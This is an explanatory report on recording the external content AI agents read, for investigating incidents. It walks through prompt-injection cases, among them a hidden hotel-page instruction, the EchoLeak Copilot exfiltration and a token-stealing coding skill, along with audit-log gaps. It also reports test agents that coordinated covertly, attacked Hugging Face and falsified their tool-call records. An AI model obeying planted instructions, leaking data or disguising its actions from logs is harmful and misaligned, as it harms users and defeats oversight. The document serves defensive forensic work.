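# Recording what an AI agent read: capturing retrieved content and external inputs

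## What an AI agent reads and why a record of it matters

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read from and act on outside systems, such as by searching the web, opening files, sending email or running commands. The operator (the organisation that runs the agent) gives it standing instructions, and a user gives it a task. As it works, the agent also takes in web pages, documents, emails and program output that neither of them wrote and that the user may never look at. If the agent then does harm, for example by sending a private file to a stranger or deleting a database, an investigator has to find out whether something in that material caused the act. To do that, the investigator needs a copy of the material, or at least some trace of it, in the agent's log.

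### The agent loop

Agents run on the same basic cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model only takes in text and returns text. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, does everything else, including running tools and assembling the text the model receives.

1. The user makes a request. The scaffold combines it with the operator's instructions and a description of the available tools. The result is the context: everything the model receives as input at one step.
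2. The scaffold sends the context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, that is, a request to run a command, open a page or query a service.
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the end of the context.
4. The scaffold sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

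In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model generates a command that prints the file, and the scaffold runs it and adds the file's text to the context for the next model call. Codex sends the whole history with each model call, so every later call includes that text too. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the context passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the earlier material with a shorter, partly encrypted substitute. An investigator who has only the last request Codex sent may find no readable trace of a page the agent opened an hour earlier.

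### How much of the context comes from outside

External content is anything in the context that came from outside the operator's instructions and the user's request, including web pages, emails, tool outputs and messages from other agents. In a long task, it can make up most of what the model reads. In *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined real users' sessions with current models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that tool results took up the largest share of the context and kept growing as the work went on.

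*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) presents 1,170 synthetic runs in which an agent searches the literature and develops a research idea. Tool results make up 76.5% of the characters, and the model's own reasoning makes up most of the rest. The median run has 134 messages, of which the user wrote one. A generator produced the runs step by step while an advisor with access to the intended result checked each stage, and Guo concedes that real research may be less tidy.

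The case of coding agents is less clear. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 published runs and found that tool results supplied 66–74% of the growth in context, counted in tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). But about half of the tokens in those results came from edits, after which the editor returns the changed part of the file, much of which the model had just written or already seen. The results of reading files and running commands alone supplied roughly 30% of the growth. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) had earlier put tool results at about 84% of an average step in a preliminary test of one coding scaffold, without separating out edits.

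Some much higher figures include repeated input. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that run for hours, counts 36.3 billion input tokens and 192.7 million output tokens, so output made up about 0.5% of the total. Most of the input is the same context sent again at every call, including the model's earlier output. The input count matters for storage, but it does not show how much of the material came from outside.

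### Planted instructions and misleading content

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in external content so that an agent reading it will follow them. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest of three hotels. One hotel's page contains white text on a white background, with instructions for any assistant making a booking to first email the traveller's passport scan to a certain address. The user would not see this text, but the agent receives it with the rest of the page and sends the scan.

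The trick can work because the model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one sequence of tokens. In Codex, as Bolin explains, each item in that sequence has a role, such as developer or user, which indicates how much weight it should have. Whether the model follows this weighting depends on its training, and an attacker needs only one phrasing that the model obeys despite it.

Misleading content leads the agent to a harmful act by being false or deceptive, without containing any instruction. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to shut down the servers that a company has stopped using, and an old page on the internal wiki lists the live payroll server among them, so the agent shuts it down. Nobody attacked anything, and the page may have been correct when it was written.

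*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) classes both as contextual factors, meaning conditions in the agent's surroundings rather than faults in how its developers built it. The line on the hotel page is out of place, so a person or program searching the log has a fair chance of spotting it. The wiki page looks like any other wiki page, so the error can be found only by comparing the page with the facts, which requires its exact wording on the day the agent read it.

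### EchoLeak

The best-known demonstration of indirect prompt injection against a commercial product shows how little outsiders can learn without such a record. The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a user's emails and files for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context. In January 2025 the security research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this with a single email. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

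The email contained hidden instructions. Once Copilot had added it to the model's context, the model followed the instructions and revealed private information from the same context. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recognised an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In that attack, injected text makes the system put private data into the address of a link, and the data reaches the attacker's server when someone opens the link, whereas EchoLeak worked without a click. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a chain of bypasses that defeated several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions. The discoverers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, objected to the design, saying that an email from an unprivileged sender should have no way to touch privileged data.

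EchoLeak is a proven weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ruling out earlier victims requires some record of which emails Copilot retrieved and what its answers then contained.

The official description is one sentence long. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that a command injection "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network" and gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Ezell and colleagues could only partly work out the causes from public information. Copilot's scaffold had evidently failed to filter the malicious input and to stop the harmful output, but its design was not public. An attacker could place a request in the inbox,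 but the content that would trigger the failure was poorly understood. The model may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

If the first of those last two explanations is correct, the remedy is to mark outside text more clearly. Marking would not help if the second is correct, because the fault would lie in what the model does with text it has already classed as hostile. Security researchers outside the company could see the email they had sent and the answer that came back, but they could not tell from either which explanation was correct.

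According to Ezell and colleagues, investigators would have needed detailed activity logs with the email that Copilot took in, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. They would also have needed the model's reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and the documentation and change history of Microsoft's defences, including the patch. With these records, they could have identified the causes more precisely, judged whether the patch was adequate and measured the remaining risk. This is one reason Ezell and colleagues want developers to store complete inputs and outputs by default.

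### What an investigator has to establish

In any incident where outside content is suspected, an investigator also has to establish what the agent saw, when it saw it, where it came from and whether it affected what the agent did.

*What the agent saw* is the text that entered its context, which can differ from the text at the source. Scaffolds strip formatting from pages and truncate long results. In the coding runs that Kumar analysed, fewer than 1% of tool results showed signs of truncation, but 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one that did. In those cases, a full copy of the source would include passages that did not reach the model at that step. An instruction in the missing part could not have affected the agent unless the agent later retrieved that part with a narrower query, as agents in these runs often did.

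The point at which an agent read something matters because content can influence only the agent's later actions and may not stay in the context. Compaction can remove it, and some scaffolds drop old tool results. SWE-agent, a research scaffold for coding, replaces results beyond a certain age with a short placeholder, and Lindenbauer and colleagues set the limit at ten steps in their main tests. A page that the agent read at step 5 may be gone from the context by step 20, while a plan the model wrote based on it remains. The date and time also matter, since a web page's wording may have changed a week later.

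*Where it came from* means the address, sender, file or tool behind each passage, and the tool call that fetched it. Careless logging can lose this link. In 723 of the 1,170 research runs that Guo released, a call identifier occurs more than once, and Guo warns that software that treats identifiers as unique within a run can silently attach results to the wrong calls. In an incident log, that mistake would attribute a planted instruction to the wrong source.

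*Whether the content made a difference* is the hardest thing to establish. A malicious line that entered the context before a harmful act is a good reason for suspicion, but the agent might have done the same without it. Reasoning traces help when they mention the line, although Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. Running the agent again from the recorded inputs with the suspect content removed is a firmer check, but it is possible only if the log holds those inputs in full.

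### How a complete record can clear a source

A log of what an agent read can clear an innocent party as well as help catch an attacker. Suppose an agent tidying a shared folder deletes a client's contracts a minute after reading a supplier's help page, and suspicion falls on the supplier. If the operator has kept everything that entered the context, an investigator can go through the instructions, the user's request, the help page and the list of files, and find that nothing in them asked for the deletion or gave a false reason for it. This clears the supplier, and the investigator can turn to the model's training, the operator's instructions or the scaffold. Without the copy, nobody can check the supplier's claim that the page was harmless, because the page may have changed since.

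Ezell and colleagues mention a case in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine made changes that nobody had intended and left the computer unusable. A copy of all the command output that the agent read would show whether any of it had suggested those changes.

Clearing a source of blame takes a more complete record than accusing it. One planted instruction is enough to raise suspicion, even if half the log is missing, but an investigator can conclude that the agent read no instruction to take the action only if the log is complete. The log also needs careful reading, because encoded text that looks like gibberish to a person skimming it can still influence a model, and a page can mislead an agent without requesting anything. The operator usually keeps the log and benefits if someone else's web page gets the blame, so a supplier or email sender has reason to want proof that the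 log is complete.

### What keeping it all costs

A full record of what an agent reads can take a lot of storage, because long runs push a great deal of text through the model. The median trial of *SWE-Marathon* went through 7.6 million tokens, even if much of that was repetition. Full logs also create a copyright risk, because other people own most of the pages and documents an agent reads and may not have allowed copies. The emails and files can also contain personal details about people, many of whom have never dealt with the agent, and the log is one more place those details can leak from.

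## Where content can be captured between its source and the model

A capture point is a place between the source and the model where software can copy content into the log. A web page passes through several capture points and changes form along the way, so accurate copies made at different points can differ in wording and length. The hotel page from the earlier example, which has white text on a white background, shows how this happens.

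### From the server to the context

The agent's tool requests the page, and the hotel's server sends back bytes containing the page's source code, which includes the visible text, the hidden line, the styling that hides it, and links to scripts and pictures. If the tool runs on the operator's machines, the operator can save the bytes once they are decrypted. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) reports that investigators who recorded the network traffic of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for groups of agents, recovered only encrypted exchanges with OpenAI.

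A browser would then run the page's scripts and apply its styling to produce what a person sees. Some agents use a browser, but simpler fetch tools skip this step, and many pages have little content until their scripts run. Anthropic states that its web fetch tool does not support pages built with JavaScript. In *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a set of trial runs, the tool returned only a title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder from a long tutorial, with none of its programming examples. An investigator who opened the same address in a browser would see the full tutorial, which the model never received.

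Extraction turns the page into plain text for the model. A tool that works from the source code keeps the line of white text because it ignores colour. A tool that takes only the text the browser displays leaves out elements marked as hidden, but it also keeps the white text, which still counts as displayed. A screenshot shows a blank strip there, so a reviewer who has only screenshots sees a harmless page. Screenshots do preserve words inside pictures, which text extraction usually drops. Some agents work from screenshots themselves, so the image is what the model received. In that case the operator needs the exact file that the scaffold sent, because shrinking an image can change which text is legible.

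The tool or the scaffold may then shorten the text. Anthropic's fetch tool cuts a page at a token limit that the operator can set. In one of the trial runs, the site's navigation menu used up the entire 5,000-token limit, and the text broke off in the middle of a link before the tutorial began. Newer versions of the tool also let Claude, Anthropic's model, write and run code that filters a page so that only part reaches the context. A fixed limit always cuts in the same way, but Claude writes a new filter each time, so an operator that does not save the filter cannot later work out why one passage got through and another did not.

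Shortening can also make an accurate page misleading. Suppose the wiki page that listed the payroll server as unused ended with a warning that the list was out of date, but the scaffold's length limit cut off the warning. The fault would lie with the limit, not the page's author.

The scaffold adds what remains to the context and sends it to the model. The operator can copy this final context inside the scaffold or at a gateway, a shared server that relays requests from a company's agents to model providers. But agents can bypass a gateway. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, describe finding agents that sent requests straight to providers such as OpenAI. All three work for Datadog, which sells monitoring software.

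Some scaffolds do not keep the final context. Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and compared disk images taken before and after each action. They recovered messages, tool calls and tool results from its session transcripts, but not the context as OpenClaw had assembled it for each call. An investigator would have to rebuild the context from the transcript, the settings and the memory files, some of which may have changed since. Small differences in context can matter. For example, the same request for a reminder could lead the agent either to create a scheduled job or to edit a notes file.

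A model's own account of what it read can't replace a copy of the content. In the trial runs of Anthropic's fetch tool, Claude gave the length of one page as 13,700 characters in one run and 14,200 in another, while the script that made the request counted 25,925.

| Capture point | What the copy holds | What it lacks | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes received | Page source, including hidden text | Text that scripts load later, unless the copy covers those responses too | Whoever runs the tool |
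| Rendered page | Text after scripts have run, or a picture of the layout | In a picture, hidden text and anything outside the frame | Whoever runs the browser |
| Extracted text | The words the tool took from the page | Layout, colour and usually words inside pictures | Whoever runs the tool |
| Shortened text | The part that survived truncation or filtering | The discarded part | Whoever runs the tool or scaffold |
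| Final context | Everything the model received in one call | The page's original form and, without labels, the origin of each passage | Operator or model provider |

### Pairing the bytes with the final context

The two copies to keep are the bytes as they arrived, which show what the source served, and the final context, which shows what the model saw. With the hotel page, an investigator would look for the white line in both. If both contain it, the page carried the instruction and the model received it. If only the bytes contain it, somebody planted an instruction, but the tool or the scaffold removed it before that step, and the investigator has to look further for the cause. If only the context contains it, the line came from somewhere other than this page, which is good evidence that the hotel wasn't responsible.

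The operator can usually recreate the intermediate stages by running the same version of the extraction tool on the saved bytes. It cannot recreate a one-off filter that the model wrote, so the log has to include the filter's code and output. For pages that scripts assemble, the saved bytes have to include every response the browser received, because the first may contain none of the page's content.

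The captured bytes show what arrived, but an attacker on the network could have altered the page after the server sent it. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026), a defence that blocks injected actions, explicitly assumes that this has not happened. A server can also send agents a different version of a page from the one it sends everyone else, so a copy made later in an ordinary browser cannot establish what the agent received.

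The final context also needs labels linking each passage to the tool call that fetched it. Agent-Sentry goes further and records where each value in a tool call came from and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. The agent reports this itself, and Sequeira and colleagues do not fully trust its reports on their own.

### When the model provider runs the search

Model providers also offer search and fetch tools that run on their own servers. The provider requests the page, extracts the text and adds it to the context, and the operator sees only what the response includes.

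According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the operator receives each search result's address, title, date of last update, and encrypted content. To continue the conversation, the operator sends the encrypted content back unchanged, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it to restore the results to the context. The only readable text from the pages is in the citations, which quote up to 150 characters each. A model is unlikely to cite an instruction that hijacked it, so an operator could save every request and response and still have no readable copy of the instruction.

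Two settings can leave the operator with even less. When Claude has filtered results with code, the response includes them by default, but the operator can choose to leave them out, which also removes the search queries and result addresses. Anthropic also lists basic search as eligible for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep a customer's data after responding. An operator with this arrangement cannot count on Anthropic for a readable copy later.

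Anthropic's fetch tool gives the operator much more. Anthropic's example response contains the page's text, address and retrieval time, and the tool returns PDF files as encoded data. The text may come from a cached copy that differs from the current page, although Anthropic has since added a way to bypass the cache.

OpenAI's search tool gives the operator a list of the model's actions, such as searching, opening a page or looking for a phrase within it. Citations in the answer give each source's address and title. On request, OpenAI also supplies every address the model consulted, often a longer list than the citations. Some entries are live feeds for sport, weather or finance, whose content will have changed by the time an investigator looks. OpenAI lists an option to include search results in the response, but the instructions for it in OpenAI's guide concern image searches.

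The list of addresses does not show which words the model received from each page. OpenAI lets the operator set roughly how much search material reaches the model, and the tool caps how much it returns unless the operator lifts the cap. The operator can also restrict the tool to cached or indexed results, in which case the live page may differ from the version the model read.

An operator that needs the text can run its own fetch tool, so that pages pass through its scaffold. It could instead request the listed addresses again right after the search, which is easier to add to an existing system but gives weaker evidence, because the second request may return a different page.

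### Email, document indexes and tool descriptions

Saving every web page would still miss much of what an agent reads. An email, for instance, often contains both a plain-text and a formatted version of its text, which may differ. The operator needs to save the raw message, including its sender information and attachments, as well as the version that the mail tool passed on. OpenClaw does part of this for files that users send it. Gruber and Hilgert found that it saves each file in a folder and notes the location in the transcript, so an examiner can match the attachment to its message.

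Sequeira and colleagues treat tools that read emails and attachments as untrusted, because outsiders write the content, and tools that read contacts and drafts as trusted. This division helps in sorting a log, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to leave out, because a draft may contain text that the user pasted from a stranger's email.

Company assistants such as Copilot often search an index of documents cut into short passages, and only the passages that best match the question enter the context. The index changes whenever someone adds, edits or deletes a document, so the same search may return different passages a month later. The log therefore needs the text of each passage, along with its source document and version. OpenAI's hosted file search lets the operator request the search results along with the answer.

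Tool descriptions reach the model before it has opened anything. An outside company that supplies a tool usually writes its description too, and anyone who can change that text can plant an instruction in it. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw sometimes recorded the tools' names and the lengths of their descriptions, but not the full text. Its runtime logs also listed the tools available in a run, but OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours. An operator can keep the full text by saving each description once, and again whenever it changes.

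### Memory files, summaries and sub-agents

Some external content returns to the model through notes the agent wrote earlier. OpenClaw keeps daily notes and a longer-term memory file, and its instructions direct the agent to read the two most recent daily notes when a session starts. If an agent copies a planted instruction from a web page into its notes, the instruction can take effect the next day, in a session whose log contains no web page. Gruber and Hilgert explain that an examiner can partly rebuild earlier versions of such files from the edits in the transcript. Those edits do not include changes the user made directly, so copying each memory file when the scaffold loads it is safer.

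Compaction creates a similar problem within a single session, because a false claim from a web page can reappear in the summary without its source, as though the agent had established it. OpenClaw marks in the transcript where it compacted the context. An investigator needs both the summary and the text before that mark, because only the earlier text shows where the claim came from.

An agent may also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, a temporary agent with its own context. In OpenClaw, the main agent's transcript records the task it gave and a summary of the result, while the pages the sub-agent read are in a separate transcript. An operator that saves only the main transcript loses those pages. Gruber and Hilgert also warn that the main agent's instructions appear in the sub-agent's transcript under the "user" role. A careless examiner could attribute those instructions to a person.

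### Messages from other agents

Agents can also read messages from one another, including through channels their operator never meant them to use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised in an internal software repository. About 700 joined the attack.

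The messages were external content for every agent that read them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that the agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. The board was a misuse of the repository, so its messages reached the agents as ordinary tool output. Recording agent-to-agent messages only from an official messaging channel would have missed them.

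Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could reconstruct how requests spread by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The board alone could not show how readers reacted, and the transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, would have been much harder to connect without the board.

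Both records had gaps. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' isolated environments had reset. METR estimates that the transcripts held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each action took place.

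The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had made some tool calls appear to run a different command from the one that ran. All the cases that METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR found no sign that agents had deleted messages from the board, but it could not rule this out, because OpenAI made its copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted the repository. A record is more trustworthy if the operator promptly copies it to a place the agent cannot reach. A second, separately written record also helps. Gruber and Hilgert point out that in OpenClaw, tool calls that appear in the runtime log but not in the transcript can suggest that somebody has altered the transcript.

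### Commands that run before the model reads anything

Outside content can also do harm without the model reading it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can load skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task. A downloaded software project can include skills, and a skill can contain commands that the scaffold runs, replacing each with its output before sending the text to the model. The feature is meant to let skills include current information, such as the latest changes to a project.

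For *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026), Datadog Security Labs tested a real malicious skill called Clawsights. It was presented as a leaderboard for Claude Code users, but it contained instructions for the agent to send the user's access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code, to an outside server. The researchers changed the destination to their own server and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the theft and refused.

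The researchers then rewrote the skill so that the scaffold would carry out the theft by running embedded commands while it prepared the text for the model. The scaffold had already sent off the token when the model received the text and responded that it would not execute the skill.

A log of model inputs and outputs would be misleading in this case. It would contain the model's refusal and the prepared text without the original commands, so an investigator would probably conclude that the attack had failed. Levine and colleagues also conclude from the test that such logs can miss commands that run before the model receives the text. Datadog sells products that watch for this kind of activity, but the argument follows from the scaffold's order of operations and does not depend on those products.

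To find the cause, an investigator needs the skill file as it was on disk, the commands that the scaffold ran, and the network connections they made. Datadog Security Labs also found a setting that organisations can use to stop skills from running embedded commands, which prevents this attack. Its follow-up, *Before the first prompt* (2026), covers project code that can run after a developer marks a project as trusted but before the developer types anything. If the harm happens then, the session's prompt log is still empty.

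## What logging standards, products and laws record today

Most current logging tools can copy the text an agent reads, but only do so if the operator turns this on. By default they record that a tool ran, how long it took and how many tokens the model processed. Some products also log references to documents without copying the text. The personal assistant OpenClaw keeps more of what its agent reads than the monitoring software that large companies use does.

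### OpenTelemetry's fields for what a model receives

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for the data programs emit about how they run. Companies that follow it can send data from many programs to one monitoring product. The basic unit is the span, a record of a single operation with a start, an end and named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls, document searches and tool runs, so one step of an agent usually produces several spans.

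Each field has a requirement level. Software that follows the conventions always fills in the required fields and normally fills in the recommended ones, but opt-in fields stay empty until somebody turns them on. In the April 2026 text, every field that would hold the wording of external content is opt-in:

- `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the chat history sent to the model, in order, including earlier tool results.
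- `gen_ai.tool.call.result` holds what one tool returned.
- `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` lists the documents that a search found. Each entry should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, but it does not need the text.
- `gen_ai.system_instructions` and `gen_ai.tool.definitions` hold the operator's instructions and the descriptions of the available tools.

An operator needs the input messages, the instructions and the tool definitions to record the whole final context. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are "likely to contain sensitive information including user/PII data" (PII is personally identifiable information). It advises software makers not to capture inputs and outputs by default, citing personal data, storage costs, regulation and access. Access is a concern because engineers who need to see whether a system is running may have no legitimate reason to read its users'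 emails.

If the operator of the hotel-booking agent never changed the defaults, the log would show that the agent ran a page-fetching tool at a certain time and that the next model call took in several thousand more tokens than the one before. It would contain neither the page nor its address, because recording a tool call's results and arguments is opt-in. An investigator would know that something large had entered the context but would need another log to find out what it was.

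The tool-result field covers only successful calls. When a call fails, the span records a class of error, such as a timeout, but the scaffold may pass the full error text to the model. Whoever controls a web server can write anything on its error page. That text would appear in the input messages of the next call, so an operator that captures tool results but not messages could miss an instruction planted there. OpenTelemetry also lets software makers offer settings that filter or truncate messages, so an investigator needs to know which settings were in force as well as whether capture was on.

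The span for each tool run normally includes that tool's description. A planted instruction in the description of a tool the agent never called would appear only in the tool definitions, which OpenTelemetry advised against recording by default because they can be large.

### Storing the content elsewhere

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to treat content: record none of it (the default), write it on the spans, or store it in a separate system and put a reference on the span. It recommends separate storage for live systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data, because the operator can then limit who reads the content without hiding the rest of the log. Writing content on the spans suits test systems better.

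Software that supports separate storage can give the operator a hook for running their own code, which receives the instructions, inputs and outputs, uploads them, and writes a reference to the stored copy. Many busy systems keep only a sample of their spans to save money, but OpenTelemetry recommends running the hook for every call, so the store can hold the text of a call even if the system discarded its span.

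The hook can also change the content before saving it, for instance by blanking out names. This helps protect privacy, but the saved text may then differ from what the model received, so an investigator needs to know what the operator's code changed.

OpenTelemetry has not settled how a span should refer to its content. The April text has only a "TODO" there, so each operator devises its own method. An outside investigator may therefore need the operator's help to match a span to its content.

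The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice sends readers to a separate repository for generative AI. *Gen AI*, the project's list of field names, still carries the definitions and the warning about personal data but marks each current field as moved. It also softens the advice on tool definitions, discouraging only the optional parts by default. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, the new repository was still marked as in development on 21 August 2026 and had no official release. An operator that expects to consult its logs years later should save the version of the conventions with them.

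### What coding agents send to company monitoring

Products for software developers follow the same default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a May 2026 walkthrough, uses the Copilot assistant in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. By default, the exported data covers model names, token counts and durations. The `captureContent` setting adds the full prompts, tool descriptions, arguments and tool results.

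Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, takes the same approach in its connections to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other coding agents. These connections send the model name, token use, tool names and timing, but prompts and tool results stay on the developer's machine unless someone chooses to share them.

A security team that relies on these defaults can see that a developer's agent ran a command at 3 p.m. but not what the agent had read beforehand. If a copy of that content exists, it is probably on the developer's laptop, in whatever files that agent keeps. The team therefore has to secure the laptop before the agent or the developer deletes those files.

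### Microsoft's audit record for Copilot

Microsoft's audit log for Copilot mainly records references to the content Copilot accessed, rather than the content itself. The log is part of the standard audit service, and an organisation with auditing switched on gets records of Copilot use without further setup. Each record identifies the user, the time and the application. According to Microsoft's documentation, the `AccessedResources` property lists the files, emails and other items Copilot accessed to answer a request.

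| Field | What it holds | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| `ID` | Identifier of the file, email or chat message | Finds the item, if it still exists |
| `SiteUrl` | Web address or full file path | Shows where the item was |
| `ListItemUniqueId` | Identifier of an item in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service | Finds the item within SharePoint |
| `Name` | Readable name, such as a file name | Helps a person search, though two files can share a name |
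| `Type` | File extension or kind of resource | Separates documents from other items |
| `SensitivityLabelId` | Identifier of the item's confidentiality label | Shows whether Copilot had access to labelled material |
| `Action` | What Copilot did, such as read, create or modify | Separates what Copilot read from what it changed |
| `Status` | Whether the action succeeded | Helps rule out items that Copilot failed to open |
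| `PolicyDetails` | The policy that blocked or restricted access | Explains why Copilot could not use an item |
| `XPIADetected` | Whether Microsoft detected an injection attempt in the item | Points to a suspect item |

XPIA, or cross prompt injection attack, is Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's sample entry for a Word file called Document1.docx records the action as a read and includes the file's address and label, but none of the file's text.

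These references help investigators narrow a search. In an attack like EchoLeak, the record should include the identifier of the attacker's email, and a company could search its logs for every user whose Copilot had opened the same message. In the payroll example, the record would identify the wiki page and when the agent read it. If the wiki keeps old versions, the investigator could recover the wording the page had then and find the false line.

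The documented fields in the Copilot record do not include a version number or a hash of the item, so an investigator who opens the file today cannot tell from the record whether it has changed. If it has changed and nobody kept the old version, the investigator cannot recover what Copilot read. The fields also do not show which passages reached the model. A 200-page manual might contribute one paragraph to an answer, so finding a planted line in the manual is poor evidence that the model read that line.

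The record also omits the text of the conversation. Its `Messages` property contains an identifier for the prompt and for each response, and a flag for attempts by the user to break the model's rules. An investigator has to look elsewhere for what the user asked or what Copilot answered.

An injection flag set to true is a good lead, but a value of false may mean either that the item is harmless or that Microsoft's detection missed the attack. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, so an investigator should not treat an email as safe just because the flag is false.

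Microsoft charges extra to keep records for other companies' AI applications. An organisation has to turn on usage-based billing, and Microsoft then keeps the records for 180 days.

### A file that Copilot used without logging it

References also depend on the product writing them every time. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025), by Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio, describes a case where Microsoft 365 Copilot did not. When Korman asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally showed that it had opened the file. When he asked for a summary that didn't link to the file, Copilot still wrote one, but the log had no reference to the file.

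An employee planning to take confidential documents to a new job could have used this to read them through Copilot without leaving the usual trace. The problem would also mislead someone investigating an injection, because the document that carried the instruction might be missing from the list. Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which fixed it in August 2025. He says the company declined to list it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and had no plans to notify customers.

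The fix does not restore entries that Copilot never wrote. If the log for an incident before the fix has no reference to a file, an investigator cannot safely conclude that Copilot did not access it. An employee could also have caused the gap by accident, because an ordinary prompt triggered it.

### OpenClaw's session transcripts

Gruber and Hilgert found a much fuller record in OpenClaw. They tested one version on a Debian Linux virtual machine. They compared disk images, and they also read the program's source code to learn where it might store data. After filtering out operating system activity, they opened the files that each action had changed and checked their contents against the inputs they had supplied.

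The most useful files were the session transcripts, in which OpenClaw writes one line for each tool call with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. A later line repeats the identifier and adds the output, the time and whether the call failed. For shell commands, it may also include the duration and exit code.

If OpenClaw had booked the hotel, its transcript would by default hold the text that the fetching tool returned, probably along with the page's address. An investigator could read the planted line there. Deleting the session would not immediately remove this evidence, because OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index.

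The runtime logs do not last as long. OpenClaw enforces their 24-hour limit only when logging starts or someone changes the logging settings. Restarting the assistant after an incident can therefore delete older logs, so an examiner should copy them first.

OpenClaw does not save the assembled context, but an entry in the session index can partly make up for this by listing the instruction and memory files that OpenClaw inserted, with the number of characters from each. If a file's character count is different today, an examiner has reason to think that someone has edited it. But Gruber and Hilgert warn that the index entry may be missing or describe only the latest state. Backup copies of the configuration file, some with the time of the last change, help show which settings were in force.

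The findings come from one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the software was changing quickly at the time. Gruber and Hilgert also did not test how long the traces survive in everyday use. A similar tool can leave far fewer traces: in an earlier study of AutoGen, investigators recovered no structured log of tool calls, and AutoGen's developers had already deprecated its runtime logging.

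### A proposed standard that keeps only hashes

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents that would leave out the text altogether. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

The format stores hashes instead of content. A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint computed from content, and it changes if the content changes. The log entry for a tool's response holds the tool's name, a hash of the response, a link to the entry for the call and, optionally, the response's size. The format also stores only a hash of the call's arguments, so the log of a visit to the hotel's website would contain neither the page nor its address.

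The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. Operators that want them for debugging have to keep them in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the entry's identifier. Software that checks the log also has to reject any entry above 256 kilobytes, which would leave little room for raw content anyway. However, the format requires error messages in readable form, so a message that quotes an outside server could still carry external text into the log.

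An investigator who has only the log can check a copy that someone else kept, but cannot find out what the agent read. Even if the hotel still had the page exactly as it served it, the hashes would match only if the fetch tool had returned the page unaltered. If the tool had converted the page to plain text, the investigator would have to run the same tool on the hotel's copy before comparing hashes.

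The draft puts more effort into showing that nobody has altered the log. Each entry includes a hash of the entire previous entry:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1)))

SHA-256 is a standard hashing method, and JCS fixes how an entry is written out, so that two people who hash the same entry get the same result. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The editor could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system and having a component other than the agent write the log.

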